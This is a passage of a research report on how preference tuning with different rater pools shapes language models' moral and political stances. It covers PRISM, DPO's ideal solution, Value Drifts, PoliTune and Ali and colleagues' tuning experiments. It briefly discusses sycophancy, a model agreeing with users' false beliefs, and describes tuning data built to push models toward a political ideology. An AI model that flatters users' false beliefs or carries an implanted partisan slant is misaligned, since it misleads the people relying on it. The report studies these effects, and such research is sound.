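Each of these labels predicts an individual's preferences only imperfectly. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which studied whether language models can learn to predict how particular people judge a text, found that background information alone was not enough. Predictions improved when the models could learn from the person's other judgments, and adding background information then brought no further improvement. A likely reason is that people vary a good deal within any group. A pool of conservatives will normally contain some who would defend the doctor,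 and their ratings weaken what a model learns from the rest of the pool.

A more direct method is to ask every recruit to judge a dozen acts that resemble the test acts, and to form the pools from those verdicts. This means the researchers can't describe the result as what liberals or conservatives teach a model. That matters little when testing whether a verdict survives opposition, because the test requires raters who oppose the verdict, whatever party they support.

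### The raters' own prompts or a shared set

Prompts that people choose for themselves resemble ordinary use, and people may judge the answers differently when the question is their own. Zhang and colleagues supplied the prompts in their survey and list this as a limitation. But when raters choose their own prompts, any difference between the pools may come from the topics they chose. Suppose an American pool often asks about abortion and an Italian pool almost never does. If the models tuned on the two pools disagree about abortion, this may be because only one of them received much feedback on it. If they agree, the Italian model may have kept the base model's answers because it received so little feedback on the subject.

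In PRISM, the pools differ in the answers they rate as well as the topics they raise. After the opening turn, a conversation continues with the model that the participant rated highest, and the participant rates two answers from that model at each later turn, so raters influence which answers they see. A researcher who uses PRISM to compare models tuned on different pools should keep to the opening turns and, if there are enough, to those on topics that both pools raised.

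Showing every pool the same prompts with the same answers is better for comparing moral verdicts, because differences in the feedback can then come only from the raters or from chance.

The prompts also have to raise moral questions. PRISM's unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture, while the controversy instruction led to more conversations about abortion, gender identity and the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Ratings of recipes teach a model mostly about usefulness and style, but they make a good control. If copies tuned on recipe ratings disagree about the doctor as often as copies tuned on moral ratings, the moral content of the feedback probably didn't cause the disagreement.

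Raters given moral prompts don't necessarily judge the morality of the answers. Across PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that answers with a list scored about 7 points higher than comparable answers without one, and refusals about 9 points lower. In conversations where at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. Training on these choices teaches a copy to give an answer, but not which verdict to give. Such surface features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, so raters were responding mostly to other things.

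Petrova and colleagues asked participants which model did better on several qualities and which was better overall. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when participants picked an overall winner. Participants chose their own conversation topics, and most apparently saw no ethical difference between the two models. DPO can't learn a preference from a tie, and someone who sees no ethical difference but still picks an overall winner has chosen on other grounds. Researchers who want feedback on verdicts could ask raters which answer reaches the right conclusion, and ask separately which is better written.

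### Raters can only choose among the answers they see

Well-chosen raters and prompts are of little use if every answer takes the same side. Since models write the answers, shared pretraining can also produce agreement by making the answers alike. Having several models write them helps only if those models differ.

To measure how much they differ, Zhang and colleagues selected three answers to each of 60 prompts, one from each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Each participant saw 20 prompts. The researchers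 scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a choice from the opposite end as 0, then averaged the scores to get the person's position on each dimension. They also had 21 models write their own answers to the same prompts and used another model, GPT-4o, to place those answers on the same scale.

The participants were spread widely over both dimensions, whereas nearly all the models, when writing in English, clustered at the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest score on both dimensions. Some of the spread among people is due to chance, because each person's average is based on fewer prompts than a model's. The models' answers varied a little more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

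For anyone planning to collect ratings, the contents of each set of answers matter more than the models' averages. Datasets usually show a rater at most four answers. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values for 15% of prompts and survival values for 30%, averaged over the models. Collecting more answers in the same way would help only slowly. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a set would need 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

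As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of prompts with at least one traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose to 53%.

They also tested whether the wider choice affects tuning. They paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and always picked the answer it judged to better express a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers used these choices to further tune two instruction-tuned Llama models, and GPT-4o then judged whether the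 tuned or the original model expressed the value better. With independently written answers, whether from one model or 21, the tuned models won only about half the time, as expected by chance. With negatively correlated answers, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

A simulated rater who cared only about traditional values therefore taught the models almost nothing through PRISM's original answers. Human raters, who care about many things at once, would presumably teach them even less about those values. If copies tuned on PRISM subgroups agree, the cause may be the answers the subgroups had to choose from. One limit of the experiment is that the same model picked the preferred answers and scored the results. When the researchers checked its choices by hand, about 86% were right on traditional values and 78% on survival values. Another limit is that the experiment measured the values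 that answers expressed, not moral verdicts.

Answers can express diverse values and still reach the same verdict. Four answers about the doctor might appeal to compassion, autonomy, dignity and the family's wishes, yet all permit the act. A study of verdicts should therefore ask for one answer that condemns the act and one that permits it, of similar length and tone. A wide value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers express clearly different values, also gives the model more to learn from during tuning. But a model may argue badly for the verdict it is less likely to give, and raters may reject a weak condemnation without rejecting its conclusion. People who hold each view could edit the answers that support it before anyone rates them.

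### Checks to run before tuning

A pilot study can show, before anyone pays for tuning, that two pools' ratings are too similar to teach models different things. For example, ten liberals and ten conservatives could each compare the same 200 pairs of answers, all about controversial acts.

The researcher starts by reading the answers and counting the pairs that support opposite verdicts. In a set of 200 pairs, for example, there might be 50 of these, along with 90 in which both answers condemn the act, 40 in which both permit it, and 20 in which at least one gives no verdict. A rater can reward one verdict over the other only in the 50 opposed pairs, a quarter of the set.

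The next thing to measure is how often the pools disagree on identical pairs. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates how likely two groups are to have opposite preferences between a pair of models, and the same calculation works for a pair of answers. Suppose the majorities of the two pools prefer different answers in 45 of the 200 pairs, and 30 of those 45 are among the 50 pairs whose answers give opposite verdicts. The pools then disagree on 22.5% of all pairs, but a third of that disagreement concerns something other than the verdict. They disagree about whether the act is wrong on only 15% of all pairs.

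Opposite majorities can also arise by chance. If all twenty raters chose by coin toss, the two pools would have opposite majorities on about 28% of pairs, so the researcher also has to check agreement within the pools. The table gives three possible results for a pair with opposite verdicts. Its percentages are the chances that two randomly picked raters prefer the same answer.

| Raters who prefer the answer permitting the act | Two raters from one pool agree | A liberal and a conservative agree |
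|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 liberals, 2 of 10 conservatives | 64% | 32% |
| 6 of 10 liberals, 4 of 10 conservatives | 47% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 liberals, 9 of 10 conservatives | 80% | 82% |

When the pools split eight to two in opposite directions, raters agree with their own pool about twice as often as with the other. When they split six to four, the majorities are still opposed, but a liberal is about as likely to agree with a conservative as with another liberal, so training on that pair teaches each copy little about its raters. In the last row, raters in both pools want much the same thing.

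*GRASP* (2023), a framework for analysing disagreement between groups of raters, uses a comparable index, which divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A value of 1 means no difference. The index was slightly higher, at 1.185, for men from one region. It was 0.601 for people aged 30 to 50 from another region, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. The second group's label would be a poor basis for recruiting a pool.

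PRISM is badly suited to these checks because almost every prompt has only one rater. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with their sampling method, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. For 44% of the comparisons, the raters explained their choice, which helps to show whether they chose an answer for its conclusion or its style.

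In the pilot, the researcher might keep only the pairs on which at least eight of ten raters in one pool prefer one answer and at least eight of ten in the other pool prefer the other. If raters chose at random, fewer than one pair in a hundred would pass. If 20 of the 30 pairs with opposite verdicts pass, a tenth of the original set can teach the copies different verdicts, and the researcher should write more pairs like those 20 before tuning anything. Because the researcher picked the 20 pairs for their disagreement, chance will have exaggerated some of it, so new raters from both pools should judge them again.

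## Tuning strongly enough for the raters to make a difference

Preference tuning penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, so two copies of the same model can still agree after being tuned on rater pools that disagree sharply about well-chosen pairs of answers. If the base model nearly always says that a doctor who helps a patient die acts wrongly, feedback from raters who think otherwise has to outweigh that tendency. For an idealised form of tuning, a short formula gives the amount of feedback needed.

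### The ideal result of preference tuning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the aim that DPO shares with tuning through a reward model. The tuned model should earn a high average reward, a number that stands for how much raters like an answer, minus β times its distance from the frozen reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The model that meets this aim perfectly has

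new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A large β is a heavy penalty and keeps the copy near its base, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

In this report β always means the penalty, so a larger β means weaker tuning, but some papers use it the opposite way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β means stronger tuning. *Value Drifts* describes a large β as holding the model in place under one tuning method but allowing larger changes under DPO, although β has the same role in its printed DPO objective as in Rafailov and colleagues' paper. Anyone comparing settings across studies should check each paper's formula first.

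Suppose that β = 1 and that the model can give only two answers about the doctor, "wrong" and "permissible". The base model says "wrong" with probability 0.95. Pool A gives "wrong" a reward of 1 and "permissible" a reward of 0, so tuning multiplies 0.95 by e, about 2.72, and leaves 0.05 unchanged. The results are 2.58 and 0.05, and dividing 2.58 by their sum gives "wrong" a probability of 0.98. Pool B gives the opposite rewards, so 0.95 is unchanged, 0.05 grows to 0.136, and the tuned copy says "wrong" with probability 0.87. Both copies usually say "wrong", even though the pools rewarded opposite answers.

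If the base model had started at 0.55, close to even, the same rewards would have produced copies at 0.77 and 0.31, which would usually give opposite verdicts.

The base margin measures this difference in starting points, as how strongly the base model favours one verdict over the other before tuning. It is conveniently expressed as the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the base model gives to the verdict it favours. The margin is 2.94 when p is 0.95 and 0.20 when p is 0.55. Ideal tuning raises or lowers the margin by the difference in reward between the two verdicts, divided by β. Raters therefore overturn a verdict only if tuning lowers the margin by more than its full value.

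Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about how rewards produce choices, a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of raters in the pool prefer the answer with the higher reward. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the ideal result of tuning using the share of raters, α, who prefer an answer. Tuning multiplies the base model's odds for that answer by (α / (1 − α)) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, raters overturn the base model's verdict when the share who reject it exceeds the probability the base model gave it. If that probability is 0.95, more than 95% of pool B would have to favour the doctor.

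### Sorting the results by base margin

The next table applies the same two pools, at β = 1, to acts on which the base model starts from different positions.

| Base probability of "wrong" | Base margin | Copy tuned on pool A | Copy tuned on pool B | Same usual verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.31 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.46 | No |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.60 | Yes |
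| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.00 | 0.97 | Yes |

The results in this table don't depend on whether the acts are wrong. If 80 of the 100 acts on a questionnaire had margins above 1, the copies would agree on 80% of them, and different acts would give a different rate with the same raters and tuning. A single agreement rate therefore mostly reflects how the researchers picked their questions. They should measure the base margin for each act before tuning, by asking the question many times in several wordings, and then report agreement separately for acts with small, middling and large margins. Inheritance explains agreement least well for acts with small margins.

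The raters' influence is equally large in every row, though it is hard to see in the lower ones. Pool A adds 1 to the log-odds and pool B subtracts 1, so the two copies always end up 2 apart. When the starting probability is 0.95, a researcher who records only the usual verdict will conclude that the raters made no difference. A researcher who estimates the probabilities can find the difference, but only with enough answers. In 20 answers each, copies at 0.98 and 0.87 would on average condemn the doctor about 20 and 17 times.

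Shapira and colleagues reach the same conclusion about confident models in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that the change in any yes-or-no feature of the answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base model's probability of showing the feature. The product is about 0.25 when p is 0.55 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so a base model that is sure of the facts, whatever the user believes, hardly becomes more sycophantic. However, the other factor in their result grows exponentially with the reward, so strong enough feedback can still move a confident model.

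Their analysis also reveals a complication that the two-answer example leaves out. A model can condemn the doctor in thousands of different ways, and raters will like some much more than others. Suppose the base is at 0.55, and pool B gives every permissive answer a reward of 1 and 99% of condemnations a reward of 0. The remaining 1% of condemnations are so well argued that they get a reward of 6. On average, the pool still prefers permissive answers by a wide margin. With a heavy penalty of β = 3, tuning lowers the probability of "wrong" to 0.48. With β = 1, tuning raises it to 0.69, because the exponential gives the few excellent condemnations a very large weight. Stronger tuning therefore makes the copy more likely to give the verdict its raters mostly dislike. Researchers can guard against this by testing several strengths of tuning.

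### How far real tuning falls short

The two studies later in this section that taught models opposite stances both used DPO with β = 0.1, a much lower value than in the example. At that value the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so it predicts that a pool in which 58% favour the doctor would overturn a base at 0.95. If real tuning followed this formula, base margins would rarely matter.

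Chen and colleagues found that preference tuning corrected few of the models' initial ranking errors. They used DPO to train three open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. They counted a training pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the run they present in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly when its loss on held-out data was lowest. Developers commonly stop training there because the model overfits afterwards. Most of the pairs that the trained models ranked correctly were ones that the reference models had already ranked correctly.

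DPO's loss measures how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one since tuning began, so it can fall even if the preferred answer never becomes the more probable of the two. The loss on every pair starts at 0.69, and Chen and colleagues derive how low it must go before the ranking changes. With β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.56 if the base model gave the rejected answer a probability of 0.95 and the preferred answer 0.05. The required loss drops as the base model's margin grows, and for whole paragraphs the margin can be huge. If a 200-token answer is on average 10% less probable per token than its rival, the whole answer is about 1.4 billion times less probable under the base model. The loss would have to fall to 0.11 for that answer to overtake its rival, and even under ideal tuning about 89% of the raters would have to prefer it.

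Chen and colleagues noticed that the pairs hardest to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones. This is a reason for a study of verdicts to include short answers that state little more than the conclusion. The probability a model assigns to a long answer depends on hundreds of word choices that have no bearing on whether the doctor acted wrongly.

Their result is limited evidence about moral verdicts. It comes from one dataset, and it concerns how a model ranks two prepared texts, not the verdict it gives when asked. A copy could rank most pairs the same way and still begin its own answers differently.

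The formula also covers only prompts on which the model receives feedback. Researchers usually test copies on acts that nobody rated. How the model generalises determines whether a preference learned on assisted dying, for example, carries over to the withdrawal of life support.

Training for longer, or with a smaller β, would change more rankings, but it could also make the models worse in other ways. As the models in this study moved further from their starting point, their rankings kept improving while a GPT-4 judge rated their answers lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning damages abilities acquired in pretraining. A heavily tuned copy might then change its answer because it can no longer follow the question. Researchers who tune more strongly should also test the copies on unrelated questions with known answers.

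### Which stage of training moves a model's stances

*Value Drifts* provides the most useful evidence on how easily each stage of post-training changes what a model endorses. The researchers started with four models that had only been pretrained, all small by 2026 standards: Meta's Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. They gave each model SFT and then preference tuning, and saved versions during training.

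The researchers turned prompts from the PRISM dataset into 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics that included abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate change. One question was whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". Each version of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers.

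A stance on a topic is broader than a moral verdict. An answer can support immigration for economic reasons and contain no judgment that any act is right or wrong, though answers about the death penalty or abortion will often come close to a moral verdict.

SFT changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. Tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset's makers had set out to teach a view on immigration.

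For preference tuning, the researchers used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three methods: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO tunes through a reward model. SimPO drops the frozen copy and requires only that the preferred answer become more probable per token than the rejected one by a set amount. The table gives the changes after tuning on UltraFeedback, in the order supportive, neutral, opposed.

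| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

The study describes these changes as minimal, which is fair for most cells but not for PPO and SimPO on climate change, or for SimPO on immigration. A rise of 0.27 is larger than the one SFT on Alpaca produced for immigration. These exceptions matter when comparing rater pools because nearly all the movement was from neutral towards supportive. If liberal and conservative raters both reward forthcoming answers, both copies of the model may move in that direction. They would then agree on a stance the base model did not have, for a reason unrelated to whether that stance is correct.

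### Weak feedback or a fixed base

The changes elsewhere in the table may be small because preference tuning cannot change a stance once SFT has set it, or because the feedback provided little signal to change it. To find out which, the researchers measured the value gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

They represented each answer by its three stance probabilities and measured the distance between the two answers in a pair. If one answer supports immigration with probability 0.9, the other opposes it with probability 0.9, and both are otherwise neutral, the distance is 1.27 out of a maximum of 1.41. Two neutral answers have a distance near 0. In both popular datasets, most pairs were near the bottom of this scale. The preferred answer was often fuller or better phrased than the rejected one but took much the same stance.

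The researchers then made answer pairs with a wide value gap. A large instruction-tuned model from the Qwen family answered 9,453 prompts twice, once as a firm supporter of a position and once as a firm opponent. One version of the dataset always labeled the supporting answer as preferred, and the other reversed the labels. The two versions are like two rater pools that saw the same answers and disagreed about every pair.

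The next table shows how far apart the copies ended up when both started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat. Each figure, calculated from the study's published changes, is the share of one copy's answers that would have to change stance to match the other copy's mix of stances.

| Topic | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1% | 48% | 89% |
| Immigration | 9% | 22% | 59% |
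| Climate change action | 10% | 33% | 84% |
| Death penalty | 17% | 6% | 88% |

DPO on opposed feedback made the copies' answers diverge widely. On abortion, one copy's supportive answers rose by 0.84 and the other's opposing answers by 0.90. SFT had therefore not fixed the model's stance on abortion, though the results for standard data alone might have suggested that it had. The model had been overwhelmingly neutral before, so its base margin between support and opposition may have been small.

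On immigration, opposing answers rose by 0.46 in one copy and supportive answers rose by 0.53 in the other. The study concludes that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards, but only partly instills one it doesn't. The figures for abortion and the death penalty fit this conclusion less well, since opposing answers rose more than supportive ones on both topics. On racism, the copy trained to prefer opposing answers oddly became more supportive as well as more opposed, possibly because "supporting racism" is a confusing label for a classifier to apply.

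PPO copies trained on the same disagreement remained almost identical on abortion. The study attributes this to PPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model, and lowering that penalty did produce larger changes. But the researchers also ran PPO and SimPO with a learning rate one twentieth of DPO's. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, so this setting may explain some of the gap between the methods, although suitable values differ between them.

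PPO did not always leave models' stances largely unchanged, either. After SFT on Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO with the oppose-preferring labels raised opposing answers by 0.54 on economic and social policy and by 0.50 on religion. PPO had less effect after WildChat plausibly because it can reinforce only what the model itself writes, and a model that learned neutrality from WildChat seldom writes an opposing answer. The Alpaca figures are probably evidence about only one model, because the study reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen in all 11 topics, which two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce.

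So when two copies agree, the cause could be the raters' opinions, the value gap, the method or its settings. A paper that reports agreement without reporting the last three leaves out much of what a reader needs. The next section covers feedback from actual subgroups, whose members never disagree this completely.

### Shared SFT data as a second confound

The base probability in the tuning formula comes from the reference model, which Rafailov and colleagues take to be the model produced by SFT. The base probability that raters have to overcome therefore already reflects whatever the model learned from the SFT data. Two copies with the same SFT data can inherit the same verdict from it, even if the pretraining text favored no particular verdict.

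*Value Drifts* gives a clear example of such an inheritance. In WildChat, 72% of the conversations related to the test topics were neutral. Of 500 neutral conversations the researchers examined, 62% resembled refusals, a habit they trace to GPT-3.5. In Alpaca, by contrast, 67% of the related examples took a supportive stance. A liberal and a conservative copy built on WildChat might both decline to say whether the doctor acted wrongly. They would agree because of OpenAI's decisions about how GPT-3.5 should handle controversial questions, which reached the copies through other people's chat logs.

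Shared refusals also inflate agreement when a study counts "no verdict" as a verdict. It is safer to report shared refusals separately, along with the number of acts on which both copies gave a verdict.

A researcher who starts from a purely pretrained model can choose the SFT data, and the simplest way to check its influence is to repeat the comparison with a second SFT dataset. If both copies decline to judge the doctor after SFT on WildChat and both defend him after SFT on Alpaca, the agreement came from the SFT data in each case. Researchers cannot run this check on a ready-made instruction-tuned model, whose developer may not have published the SFT data. They can then conclude only that the copies' shared verdict came from somewhere in their common training.

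When no SFT version of a model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one before DPO by training on the preferred answers in the feedback. If researchers do this separately for each rater pool, the copies no longer have a common reference model, and part of the apparent effect of preference tuning comes from SFT on opposed answers. Using a common set of answers for SFT avoids this problem.

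These results don't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. *Value Drifts* started with finished pretrained models and explicitly left the effect of pretraining to future work. It found that SFT dominates in the sense that SFT changed stances more than later tuning on ordinary preference data did. This doesn't show how much of a model's initial stance came from its pretraining text, or whether SFT would overturn a moral verdict that the text strongly supports. A further question, which comes up with reward models, is how much preference data it takes to narrow the differences between base models.

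### Positive controls

A comparison of rater pools needs a positive control, which is a tuning run with feedback strong enough that a change is expected. This run shows whether the method can detect a change. Similarly, a laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory can't trust its other negative results.

*Value Drifts* ran this check with synthetic pairs. With DPO, the pairs shifted the model's stances and GPT-4o detected the shift, so a general inability to do either doesn't explain the small changes on standard data. With PPO on the WildChat model, even complete disagreement in the pairs moved the copies' answers on abortion by only 1%. Agreement between copies tuned on real liberals and conservatives under the same settings would therefore be no evidence about the verdict.

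Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) showed earlier, in *PoliTune*, that a small amount of strong feedback can be enough. They tried to push two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, towards the political left or right. The paper calls such models pretrained, though in practice that word can also cover instruction-tuned versions. The right-leaning data came from posts on Truth Social, whose audience is mostly conservative, and the left-leaning data came from Democratic communities on Reddit. A larger Llama model filtered the posts, wrote an instruction for each, and composed one answer in line with the chosen ideology and one against it. In a right-leaning pair about President Biden's economic policies, for instance, the preferred answer called their consequences devastating and the rejected answer called them positive.

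Agiza and colleagues tuned models on 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones, using DPO with β = 0.1 and LoRA on a single graphics processor. During training they asked the models five questions, such as what they thought of Donald Trump, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The models also took the Political Compass test, which has an economic and a social axis. On both measures, the charts show the models moving towards the ideology in their training data. Training on unstructured text, without instructions, worked poorly, so a control can fail because of the form of its data.

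*PoliTune* is evidence that tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, can still shift a model's political answers. This is the most useful part of the result for later studies, because the liberal and conservative copies in the experiments by Törnberg and colleagues and by Ali and colleagues were also tuned without changing the original parameters. *PoliTune* is weaker evidence about moral verdicts. Its five questions about parties and politicians are few and closely resemble the training material. One tuned copy did call the death penalty "morally and socially unjust", but the paper compares that answer with another tuned copy's, not with the untuned model's.

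To serve as a control, the strong run has to match the comparison in everything except the feedback, including the base model, method, β, learning rate, number of pairs and scoring. Its training data should also exclude the test acts. Otherwise a successful control may show only that the model memorised an answer, or that a higher learning rate works. It also helps to tune two copies on the same ratings with different random seeds, since the difference between them shows how much movement chance alone produces.

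The control's labels are unanimous, but raters in a real pool disagree, so a successful control does not prove that a particular pool could have changed the verdict. Researchers can make the control more like a real pool by weakening it in steps. If 80% of pool B favour the doctor, they can label 80% of the control's pairs in favour of permissive answers and the rest against. They can also mix in ordinary feedback until the opposed pairs make up the same fraction as in the real dataset.

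Suppose 40 verdicts in the test, including the one on the doctor, have base margins between 2 and 3. The unanimous control overturns 32 of them, the 80% control overturns 20, and pool B's ratings overturn only 3. Pool B's feedback was then much weaker than its stated opinions would suggest, perhaps because its members rewarded good writing, and it is unremarkable that the verdict on the doctor survived. If pool B's ratings had also overturned 20 of the 40, that would supply the figure of one half that the earlier calculation needed, and the verdict's survival would be a modest reason to prefer tracking to inheritance. If the verdict also survived the unanimous control, it would be one of only eight that did, and the researchers could ask what those eight have in common.

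## What models tuned on different raters have done

Positive controls use unanimous feedback, but real liberals agree with conservatives about many things and disagree among themselves, so their ratings might shift a model only slightly. Three experiments with human ratings are relevant here, though none measured moral verdicts and only one compared raters who had judged the same set of answers.

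### Liberal and conservative ratings of the same answers

In the study by Ali and colleagues, 1,095 participants each rated five answers on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The model that wrote the answers was sometimes told to answer like a Republican voter, like a believer in patriarchy, or with a focus on empathy or equality. Participants therefore probably saw a wider range of values than the model would have expressed without these instructions.

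The groups' ratings differed less than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, conservatives rated answers about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the underlying figure is an odds ratio of 1.27. If half the liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, that ratio would mean about 56% of conservatives agreed. The researchers found no significant political difference in toxicity ratings. Raters within each group also disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

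The researchers then used DPO to tune a separate copy of each of seven open models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings per group. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, were already post-trained, and had been altered to refuse less. GPT-4o-mini scored the copies' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no. The table shows both as points out of 100. Its intervals are approximate, calculated from the published differences and p-values.

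| Pools compared | Quality scored | Difference between copies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 4.9 higher with liberal ratings | 1.2 to 8.6 |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 4.6 higher with White ratings | 1.9 to 7.3 |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 3.5 lower with female ratings | 1.3 to 5.7 |

In their introduction, Ali and colleagues give almost the same differences, 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 points.

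GPT-4o-mini found emotional awareness in about five more answers per hundred from the liberal copies than from the conservative ones. The raters themselves differed by only about six points in the example above. The two figures come from different scales, so the comparison is loose, but the copies may have learned much of the raters' small disagreement. A larger disagreement might have produced a larger gap.

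Conservatives gave the higher ratings, but the copies tuned on their ratings got the lower scores. One possible reason is that lenient raters accept answers that a stricter judge rejects. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, the only judge, may have applied a different standard of emotional awareness than the conservatives did. The conservative copies could then have become more aware by the conservatives' standard and scored lower as a result.

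### How much chance there is in those figures

The paper prints only averages over the seven models and leaves the results for each model to a public repository. It reports no repeated training runs, so how much chance affected any one copy is unknown. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, because a lucky run with one model is unlikely to recur with the other six. Chance differences between runs would also show up as disagreement between models, and the averaging method widens the interval when models disagree. But seven models are too few to estimate that disagreement precisely, so the intervals in the table are themselves uncertain.

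Results in the supplement hint at how much tuned copies differ by chance. Ali and colleagues gave every copy 1,000 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning that has no obvious connection to ratings of emotional awareness. The liberal and conservative copies of the same model still differed by 1.6 points on average and by up to 2.8. The liberal copy did better for four models and the conservative copy for three, and the average signed difference across all seven was nearly zero. MMLU accuracy may vary more or less than emotional awareness does, but anyone who had tuned just one model and found a three-point gap would have had little reason to attribute it to the raters.

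### Raters compared with technical choices

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had even stronger effects than the raters' demographics. In their introduction, they report a 53% effect from keeping all the raters' disagreements instead of training on the majority's rating, and a 5.0-point effect from liberal feedback, but these numbers are in different units. The 53% compares two reductions in toxicity, so a fair comparison would be between the difference in those reductions and the gender gap on toxicity, both in points.

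| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 13.9 |
| All ratings or the majority's rating | 8.4 |
| Five-point or two-point rating scale | 4.4 |
| Female or male raters | 3.5 |

The training method and the treatment of disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender. The rating scale mattered about as much, since 4.4 lies well inside the interval for the gender gap. The political comparison had less data than the technical ones. Only 208 participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, so each political pool could contain at most 1,040 ratings of emotional awareness, while the technical experiments could use all 5,475 ratings of toxicity.

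Copies trained only on answers whose raters all agreed became 3.9 points less toxic than the untuned models, compared with 24.2 points for copies trained on all the ratings. Less data probably also explains part of this gap, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left few examples. But the amount of data can't explain every difference between methods. Averaging the ratings and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 22.9 points and majority voting by 15.8.

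To judge agreement, it is more useful to compare the gap between models with how far tuning moved them in total. By that measure, whether the choice of raters mattered only slightly depends on the quality being rated. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points. If the copies tuned on men's and women's ratings moved about as far, the 3.5-point gap between them was roughly a seventh of that movement. Both groups dislike toxic answers, so their ratings mostly pushed the models in the same direction. For emotional awareness, tuning on everyone's ratings raised the score by 8.3 points, and the gap between the liberal and conservative copies was more than half of that.

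### A citizens' panel and a public constitution

An earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), changed the principles given to a model rather than its raters. It asked about 1,000 adults, recruited to be broadly representative of the United States, what rules an AI system should follow. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which produced a 75-clause constitution. The aim was to compare a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on its developer's own. This comparison has the same confound of shared pretraining. However, it is a poor guide to the effect of rater pools because a clause can state a position outright, whereas ratings convey it only through many choices among answers that also differ in other ways.

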